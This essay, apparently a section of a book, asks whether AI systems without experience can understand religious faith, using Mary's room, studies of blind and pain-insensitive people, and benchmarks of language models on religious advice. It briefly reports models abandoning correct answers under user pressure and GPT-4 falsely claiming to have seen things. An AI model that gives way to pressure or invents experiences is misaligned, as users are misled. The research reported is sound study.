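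In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people's brains when they see it. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new: what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical, though he later changed his mind. If his original conclusion was right, an AI system could read everything that believers have written and still not know what it is like to have faith.

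L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), applied a similar idea to decisions. If you could become a vampire, and all your friends who had done so recommended it, you still couldn't know what it would be like for you. You also couldn't rely on your present tastes, because becoming a vampire would change them. Someone deciding whether to enter a convent may be in a similar position. This is a problem for the person choosing, but an observer who wants to forecast whether she will stay can look up how many earlier novices left.

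### Whether Mary learns a fact

David Lewis had imagined an observer who knew every physical fact about Karl, so he could hardly accept that Mary's lessons had left a fact out. He and Laurence Nemirow argued that what she gains when she sees the tomato is an ability. For Nemirow, knowing what an experience is like means being able to imagine it. Lewis also included being able to remember it and to recognise it when it comes again. On this view, Mary is like someone who has read every book about cycling and then learns to ride.

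Critics object that a person can know what an experience is like without these abilities. Someone looking at a particular shade of red knows how it looks, but an hour later she may be unable to picture that exact shade or pick it out from similar shades. Lewis's supporters can reply that she had the ability briefly, but this reply is not very satisfying, because she could see the shade and had no need to imagine it.

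If Lewis and Nemirow are right, a system that has never felt anything might know every fact about Ana's hour in the chapel and lack only a way of using what it knows. People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, and the system would have to predict her by some other method. It might still have part of the ability it seems to lack. Lewis allowed that changing someone's brain in the right way could in principle teach what experience normally teaches, and a system could perhaps learn to recognise, from a pilgrim's words, whether she was describing God's presence or just relief at sitting down. Imagining seems harder, because if picturing red means having a faint experience of red, then nothing without experience can do it.

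### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke thought that no amount of explanation would let a blind person understand colour. He reasoned that such a person might learn to call marigolds yellow and suppose that yellow was how the flowers felt to the touch. Psychologists have found that people blind from birth know much more than this. Blind children understand that only eyes can perceive colour, and blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue.

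*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared what 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people knew about how animals look. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile, then correlated the blind participants' figures with the sighted participants'. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. The blind participants did not make the piles of white, pink and grey animals that sighted participants made.

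Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Blind participants gave bats, for example, the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Inference works less well for colour, because nothing about being a flamingo implies being pink. If blind people relied mainly on remembered descriptions instead, they should have done best with colour, which sighted participants found easiest to put into words, while shape was hardest.

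The descriptions may also be missing. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and replied that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. People have little reason to mention that a crow is black when everyone they talk to can see it. Believers may likewise leave out of their letters and diaries what other believers take for granted, which would leave a language model less to learn from.

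Blind people's knowledge also tends to be coarser. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people in Kim's study both judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

In a later experiment, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025) asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. Colour would serve the purpose of half of them, such as a fairy-tale book, but not the other half, such as an instruction manual.

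The researchers set aside 40 of the sighted participants as a standard. The other sighted participants' estimates correlated with this standard at 0.72 on average, and the blind participants' at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for the objects that colour would help. One blind participant had never seen a book but knew what the people who make them are trying to do, and explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

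A sighted participant explained the same answer by describing the books at home. When asked about manuals, GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", though it had never seen anything. A language model can evidently give the kind of reason an experienced person gives, so its first-person report isn't enough to show that it has had the experience.

Models can do better than blind people on facts that can only be learned from someone stating them. In earlier work, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while GPT-4 correctly labels axolotls pink. Hauptman and colleagues think GPT-4 may depend more on memory where people reason about causes, and some of its estimates, such as the one for scrapbooking tape, were unlike any human answer. A model might similarly have more information than the hostel clerk about what pilgrims report feeling, but still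 badly misjudge an unusual pilgrim.

None of these tests can show whether seeing red gives a person a fact that people who have never seen it cannot have, because if a blind participant can answer a question correctly, language or inference was enough to supply the answer. But the experiments limit what a blind person could be missing, since they show that someone can lack the experience and still know what the colour resembles, what people use it for and roughly how they will react to it.

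### Judging a pain one has never felt

Colour is an imperfect comparison for faith, because seeing red seldom matters much to the person who sees it. Pain is a closer comparison because it does matter to the person who feels it, and a few people are born unable to feel it. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, these people are distressed by images of injured bodies.

Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues scanned the brains of such patients while they observed pain in others. *Walking a fine line* reports that the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond when people see others in pain, also responded in the patients. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy had more activity in some related areas. This doesn't show that they felt what the injured person felt. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out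 that the patients also used other regions at the front of the brain, so they may have inferred the person's feelings by reasoning. The shared areas may also respond to anything important, not specifically to pain.

That experiment found that when hypnosis dulled people's own pain, their brains also responded less to other people's. So people who can feel pain may use that capacity to understand it in others, even though those who can't feel it reach a similar understanding in another way.

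In a 2006 study, Danziger and colleagues asked people born unable to feel pain to rate the pain of others. They judged pain from facial expressions much as other people did. But when they watched clips of injuries without seeing a face or hearing a cry, they gave lower and more variable ratings than other people did. Those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings.

An AI system that had never felt anything might make a similar mistake about committed people, who often hide what they suffer for their commitment. If Ana came into the hostel smiling, the system would have to infer her pain from her gait and from what other people have said about knees like hers. It would also have less experience to draw on than Danziger's patients, who had presumably known fear, grief and nausea. We therefore can't use studies of people who lack one kind of experience to judge how well a system would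 do if it lacked every kind.

### Practice and the body

Some believers have to learn to feel that God is present, whereas people need no teaching to see or to feel pain. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann spent several years with members of evangelical Vineyard churches in Chicago and California, and described them in *When God Talks Back* (2012). They learned to pick out certain thoughts as coming from God, and some practised by pouring him a cup of coffee and talking to him across the table. In an experiment, Luhrmann randomly assigned Christians to imaginative prayer or to lectures on the Gospels. After a month, those who had prayed reported sharper mental images and more unusual sensory experiences, such as seeming to hear a voice.

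The assignment was random, so the prayer probably caused the difference, though participants may also have reported what they thought such prayer should produce. If the training works as Luhrmann thinks, felt faith doesn't divide people neatly into insiders and outsiders. Some church members never hear God however hard they try, and a visitor who practises may come to feel something. Luhrmann prayed with her subjects, and wrote that she had in her own way come to know God but wouldn't call herself a Christian.

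The psychologist David DeSteno gives the body an even larger role. In a New York Times essay, as Al Marzouqi and Shields summarise it, he argued that religion transforms people through physical rituals such as fasting, breathwork and communal prayer, not through doctrine or scripture. AI has no body and no capacity for compassion, gratitude or moral struggle, so the rituals can't make it moral.

This argument is about becoming good. It would apply to understanding only if nobody could understand what a ritual does without going through it, and DeSteno's own research suggests otherwise. In *How God Works*, DeSteno (2021) urges scientists to study rituals and develop therapies from them, which he says requires an open mind and respect but no particular theology. Those scientists do have bodies, however, and could try the fasting themselves. Saying that a system can't be grateful, unlike saying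 that it has no body, also takes a side on whether AI systems could have feelings.

Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi, who heads an interfaith organisation, and Joanna Shields, a former British minister for internet safety, replied to DeSteno, also in the Taipei Times (2026). They accept that AI can't become virtuous the way a meditating monk does, but say that DeSteno has misidentified the problem. In their view, the problem is who decides which values AI systems contain, and religious traditions are useful here because they preserve centuries of moral reasoning.

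That may be the right question for people who build AI systems, but it doesn't answer DeSteno's claim that a religion's power comes mostly from ritual. If he is right, the moral reasoning that a system can read is the less powerful part of a religion. The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026) reports a related worry from the anthropologist Webb Keane, who thinks that treating religion as a rule book suits scriptural religions, especially the Abrahamic ones, better than others. But a language model can learn from more than rule books, including people's accounts of how hungry they were on the third day of a fast.

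Perhaps a system could gain the missing experience through practice. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted faith to act as if they had it, by taking holy water and having masses said, and promised that belief would follow. Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, says a chatbot that regularly recited prayers would not become religious in this way, because practice can produce faith only in something with an inner life, and there is no argument showing how one arises from information processing alone. But there is no agreed explanation of how an inner life arises from brain cells either, and we don't conclude that people lack one. Haselager himself thinks it reasonable to expect that science will one day explain the capacity to understand and build it into machines.

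### If AI systems have experience, and if they don't

Informed people disagree about whether any AI system has experience now. Noema's *AI's Greatest Gift To Humanity* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that AI mimics human inner life in its output "without having any interiority at all". Leaders at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have been unusually open to the possibility. The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* reports that Rabbi Mois Navon, who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, had dinner with some of them in April 2026 and realised they were relating to Claude "like a conscious being".

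A model's words alone are poor evidence of whether it has felt faith. Anthropic had tested how often two copies of Claude drifted into spiritual talk when left in conversation. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, reports that one model, Opus 4.5, scored 5% for such talk with a partner and 98% in a monologue. Someone who took the monologues as evidence of religious experience would have to explain why nearly all of this talk disappeared with a partner. That could be possible, since people's sense of God also depends on their surroundings. Researchers can also train a model to assert that it is conscious.

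If Mary learned a fact when she saw the tomato, a system with no conscious experience is missing some facts about Ana's hour in the chapel, and more text will not supply them. It could still know that she made a promise, that she thinks the promise binds her, and that she will probably walk tomorrow. If Mary gained only an ability, the system need not be missing any facts, but it may judge people less accurately when they hide their feelings or don't mention them.

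If the system does have experience, the argument from its lack of experience fails, but Nagel's problem remains, because that experience might be nothing like ours. A system that had never been tired or afraid for a brother might find Ana as hard to imagine as we find the bat. If its experience were close to ours, it would be more like the secular doctor, who has never felt God's presence but knows what it is to be grateful. How much the doctor misses depends on what Ana felt. The doctor may be able to imagine most of it if her sense of God grew out of ordinary thoughts and feelings that she had learned to take as God's, as Luhrmann's work suggests it might have, but if God really was beside her, it may have been like nothing the doctor has felt.

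## How current language models handle religious motives

Suppose that on the twentieth evening Ana asks an AI assistant whether to keep walking on her bad knee. The assistant might recommend rest and physiotherapy and never ask why she is walking. It might learn about the vow but describe it in a way she wouldn't recognise, perhaps as a coping strategy. Or it might describe the vow well but wrongly predict that she will take the bus. Most of the recent research on language models and religion measures whether the models mention religion and what advice they give. Some studies test whether models can predict believers' survey answers, which is different from predicting what believers will do.

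### Leaving religion out

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models bring up religion when the user hasn't. The questions included "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "What happens after we die?" Most came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers and partner faith organisations contributed the rest. The researchers asked 27 models each of 150 questions once, with no other instructions. Another model then checked every answer and gave it full marks if it mentioned a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader even once.

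The models averaged 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans to each rate ten questions from 1 to 5 on how strongly they would expect an answer to refer to religion. Average ratings were around 3, or "maybe". People who were more religious gave higher ratings, but even non-religious people gave moderate ones.

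In one question, the user regretted making many mistakes over the past year and asked for advice. GPT-5.4 suggested listing the mistakes, apologising to people and writing some rules for next year, but didn't mention confession or repentance. It did suggest talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, in serious cases, but the judge found no religion in the answer. A slightly more generous judge would have given a higher score.

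The choice of questions also lowered the score. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 where models' answers differed most from people's expectations, so 0.084 is not the rate for everyday moral questions. The people surveyed were also imagining a conversation between two ordinary people. A friend who knows that Ana goes to Mass has a reason to mention prayer, but an assistant answering a stranger lacks that knowledge.

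The paper's main conclusion is that models mention religion more readily in abstract questions about death or truth than in practical ones about grief or marriage. But one passage in its results reports the reverse, with higher scores for grief and lower ones for meaning and purpose. The overall gap is better established than this difference between abstract and practical questions.

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that leave religion out of their answers lack knowledge of it or just don't realise that it matters to the user. It used 555 dilemmas, each written as if by a person asking for advice. They covered eight traditions: Sunni Islam, Judaism, Buddhism, Taoism, Roman Catholicism, Eastern Christianity, Protestantism and, for comparison, secular philosophy.

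Five models responded to each dilemma under three conditions. In the first, the user never named a faith. In the second, the model received one line describing the user as, for example, a practising Catholic who wanted to live by their faith. In the third, it received a one-page guide to giving advice in that tradition. After the model's first answer, the user pushed back, perhaps by flattering it or asking it to leave religion out. Two language models, one of which (Gemini) was also among the five tested, scored the conversation from −1, for advice against the tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise companion from the tradition would endorse.

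| Model | Faith not stated | Faith stated in one line | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Inkling | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | 0.37 |

Every model scored considerably higher when given one line stating the user's faith. For Catholics and Sunni Muslims, who fared worst when they did not name their faith, the average rose from −0.03 to 0.40. The models could evidently draw on much of what these traditions teach, but did not do so until they were told the user's faith. Ana could probably get a better answer by mentioning her vow in the question.

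Even when the user's faith was stated and the first answer was right, the models partly backed down from that answer under pressure in 17% of conversations, so a user might have to insist on it. With the one-page guide, the models backed down much less.

### Whose standard of good advice?

Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the low-scoring answers and found that they resembled secular counselling. The models treated guilt as something to relieve and vows as renegotiable once they became inconvenient. One user, whose weekly meeting clashed with Friday prayers, planned to pray alone at his desk. The model Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is an obligation, but then told him that missing it could be "a strategic choice".

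The benchmark rests on the strong assumption that advice should be judged by the texts of the user's tradition, even if the user understands the tradition differently. In one dilemma, a Catholic has to decide whether to support an assisted death for a dying father. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave advice in line with Catholic teaching and scored +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and say what was sensible. When it did, its score fell to −1. Someone who thinks an assistant should answer the question it is asked might prefer the second reply. A high score shows that a model upholds Catholic teaching under pressure, but not that it understands why this Catholic is torn.

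Two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the conversations, with no human raters. Their scores agreed closely (correlation 0.83), but two models with similar training could make the same mistakes. The judges also had the one-page guide when they scored, so models that had received it were partly working from the judges' own instructions. Reviewers who knew each tradition checked samples of the material for Islam, Judaism and Catholicism.

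Protestantism was the hardest tradition to fit into this method, because Protestants share a Bible but have no agreed standard for interpreting it. An early version used one guide for six groups of denominations. Average scores ranged from 0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas to 0.32 on Methodist ones, so the test partly measured which denomination the guide resembled. The researchers then posed 50 pastoral questions from the standpoint of seven Protestant traditions. The practical advice was the same for 78% of the questions, and they built the final test from 36 of those questions. The test therefore does not measure advice on matters that divide Protestants, such as oaths and the use of force.

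The anthropologist Webb Keane objects more generally to projects like this, arguing that a religion is not a set of principles that someone can extract and give to a machine. This objection applies least to traditions built around scripture, but *FaithfulBench* uses a written source for every tradition. Its Taoist dilemmas rest on the *Tao Te Ching*, which is a poor guide to what people do at a village temple. Ana may have learned what a vow requires by watching her grandmother keep one, and a model would not learn what she saw from the Catechism.

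Some AI companies have nevertheless consulted religious thinkers. Anthropic, for example, invited scholars to dinner. Anthropic could reply to Keane that it isn't trying to extract rules, since it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules in its published constitution for Claude. Al Marzouqi and Shields could point to the centuries of moral reasoning that religious traditions preserve. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a company still has to turn whatever it learns into documents and training examples. Wingate and colleagues also found almost no mention of religion in Claude's constitution or in OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec.

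The choice of standard matters even more when the organisation that sets it has something to sell. Gloo, an American company that provides technology to churches and other Christian organisations, tested 20 models against a Christian standard of human flourishing, and they averaged 48 out of 100 on the faith dimension. Gloo offers AI products designed for Christians, so a low score for general-purpose models is useful to it. The score also depends on whether the answers have a Christian outlook, so a model could describe Ana's faith accurately, as a good historian of religion would, and still do badly.

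Researchers can avoid choosing one religion's standard by checking whether models treat religions alike. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell 20 models that the user had always belonged to one religion and now felt drawn to another. The study covered all 182 possible changes among 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic. GPT-5.4 rated each of the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On a sample of 28 answers, its ratings agreed well with those of six people.

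The models tended to encourage people to become Catholics, Sikhs or Bahá'ís and to discourage them from leaving those faiths. They did the opposite for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. On average, Claude models slightly discouraged any change, while most others encouraged it. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven.

It can be fair to respond differently depending on the direction of a conversion. Some religions do not seek converts, and people who leave some communities can lose their families, so a thoughtful priest or rabbi might also treat the two directions differently. Israelsen and colleagues accordingly describe an asymmetry and do not call it bias. But the user gave no reason for feeling drawn to the new faith, so if a model warmly supports one conversion and questions another, its answers rest on an assumption about the person's motives or about the two religions.

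Some answers also played down what a change of religion might mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past." Some converts would agree, but others would feel that this left out the most painful part of their decision.

### Models that claim to be conscious

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure whether people see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. People who score high on "alive" see the world as full of intention rather than mechanical and indifferent. On average, the models scored lower than a sample of 5,171 adults on all four measures, with the largest gap on "alive".

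Ana's outlook is presumably near the other end of that scale, since she thinks her brother recovered because God heard her. The difference may come from how companies turn a language model into an assistant. An early version of Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to predict text, scored within the human range on "alive". The version that Meta had trained further to be a helpful and harmless assistant scored well below that range. But this compares only one pair of models, and the adults were mostly Americans who had chosen to take part. A model that describes the world as indifferent may still be able to describe how the world looks to a believer.

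In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) made models claim to be conscious by changing how they represented text internally. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for statements in which an AI affirmed or denied being conscious, then calculated the average difference between the two groups. They added this difference to the model's internal numbers while it answered questions, a technique called steering.

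The researchers steered three small models, with two to nine billion parameters each, and gave them 95 questions from the General Social Survey, the American questionnaire that Park's digital twins also answered. The table shows three of the results on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Question | Before steering | After steering | American average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? | +0.03 | +0.52 | +0.58 |
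| Is there life after death? | −0.73 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Do you control your own life? | +0.10 | +0.46 | +0.54 |

The answers moved closer to those of Americans in all five areas the researchers tested, including religion and moral values. Weakening the models' safety training, without steering them, had a similar but smaller effect. Kim and colleagues conclude that training models to deny being conscious may also suppress religious belief in their answers. They have not shown that the denials cause this, since safety training also changes other things.

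Steering made the models less human in at least one way. On a scale from 0 to 10, people gave technology such as machines an average of 1.9 for having a mind. The models were close to that figure before steering but gave 6.8 afterward. Steering also made all the survey answers more positive. Americans give positive answers on average to all three questions in the table, so some of the improvement could come from a general tendency to say yes.

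The experiment is good evidence that, inside these models, claims to be conscious are linked to answers about God. It does not show that the models became conscious, or that they understood believers any better. Their scores hardly changed on tests of working out what other people think. A model's answers about belief in God can match the average American's even if the model cannot follow a particular believer's reasons.

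### Answering for believers

Predicting a particular believer's answers is harder. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had models play the part of real people who had taken part in an international survey. The model received a profile of each person that included age, sex, education, country and religious affiliation, and had to choose that person's answer to each question. The religion part used questions from 2018 and covered 500 people in 30 countries.

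The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, chose the right answer to 41% of the religion questions, compared with 21% for random guessing. Some of the error may be unavoidable, because a profile leaves out a great deal. Two Catholic widows of the same age in the same town may disagree about whether hell exists. To know how much of the error came from the model, we would need to see how well a priest or a simple statistical formula did with the same profiles. It is more worrying that the models did worse with African respondents than with Europeans and North Americans. These models are old by now, and current ones may do better.

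Predicting a group's answers should be easier than predicting an individual's, because individual differences average out. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 models to forecast what share of a group would choose each answer to a question. A perfect forecast scores 100, and one that divides people equally among the answers scores about 0. If 70% of a group would say yes and 30% no, a forecast of 58% yes scores about 40, because it closes two fifths of the gap between an even split and the true share. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8. Models had the most trouble with groups defined by religion or ideology.

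*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study in Singapore that also found that models' accuracy depended on whom they were imitating. The models did better at imitating people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much worse at imitating Malays aged 35 to 44.

Models also tend to make the members of a group too similar. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that models standing in for human participants can misportray groups and flatten them, erasing the differences between their members. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies now consistently find too little variation in simulated samples. In *SocioBench*, Wang and colleagues found that people's answers clustered on a few options and the models' answers clustered even more. *Silicon sampling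 answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a survey of Europeans.

Flattening the differences between people would be a serious fault in a study of pilgrims. Most of the 278 Polish pilgrims surveyed by Omelan and colleagues had walked for mixed reasons. A model that imitated them might make every one devout, with religious reasons for walking. It could get the most common belief right and still miss a woman who believes in God but walked mainly to spend a month away from her job.

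These tests all compare a model's answers with people's survey answers. Phone records suggest that many Americans overstate how often they go to church, so a model could predict their answers perfectly and still be wrong about their attendance. Centaur does predict choices, but in psychology experiments that give participants little reason to keep a vow. A proper test of whether models can predict religious conduct would follow people like Ana and record whether they carried on.

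### A test that believers could judge

None of these studies tests whether believers would recognise themselves in a model's account of their motives. Researchers could find out by having believers try to tell the model's account from a fellow believer's. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar test for politics, which a person passes by explaining an opponent's views well enough to be taken for a supporter. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have run the Imitation Game with several groups, including active Christians and secular students. One person pretends to belong to a group, and a real member asks questions to find out who is pretending.

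A researcher could test a language model by asking 40 Catholics who have kept a difficult vow to each write a page about why they kept it. The model and a secular writer would each try to write the same page from only the bare facts of each case, such as what the person promised and what they gave up to keep the promise. Ten other Catholics who have kept vows would then read each real page beside the model's version and say which was real. Another ten would do the same with the secular writer's versions.

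Each comparison would produce 400 judgements. Readers who could not tell the difference would be right about half the time, and their score would rarely fall outside 45% to 55% by chance. If readers were right 54% of the time with the model and 75% with the secular writer, the model would have described the motives of people who keep vows more convincingly than an outsider who has at least made promises himself.

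The readers should also explain their choices, because they might be noticing the wrong things. They could identify a model's page by its lack of spelling mistakes, which has nothing to do with faith. Flattening could also help a model pass. If one woman wrote that she had kept her vow mostly to spite a sister who said she would break it, readers might take her for the impostor and choose the model's pious version.

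The researcher could therefore show each author the page the model wrote about her and ask whether it was true. The woman with the sister would reject hers, even if it had convinced many readers. Ana's answer would be harder to interpret. If the model wrote that she had walked purely out of gratitude to God, she might gladly agree and be wrong, because she may also have wanted a month away from her job. The researcher would learn more by also asking the model, before Ana reached the shrine, to predict what she would do if a farmer drove her two kilometres along the road.
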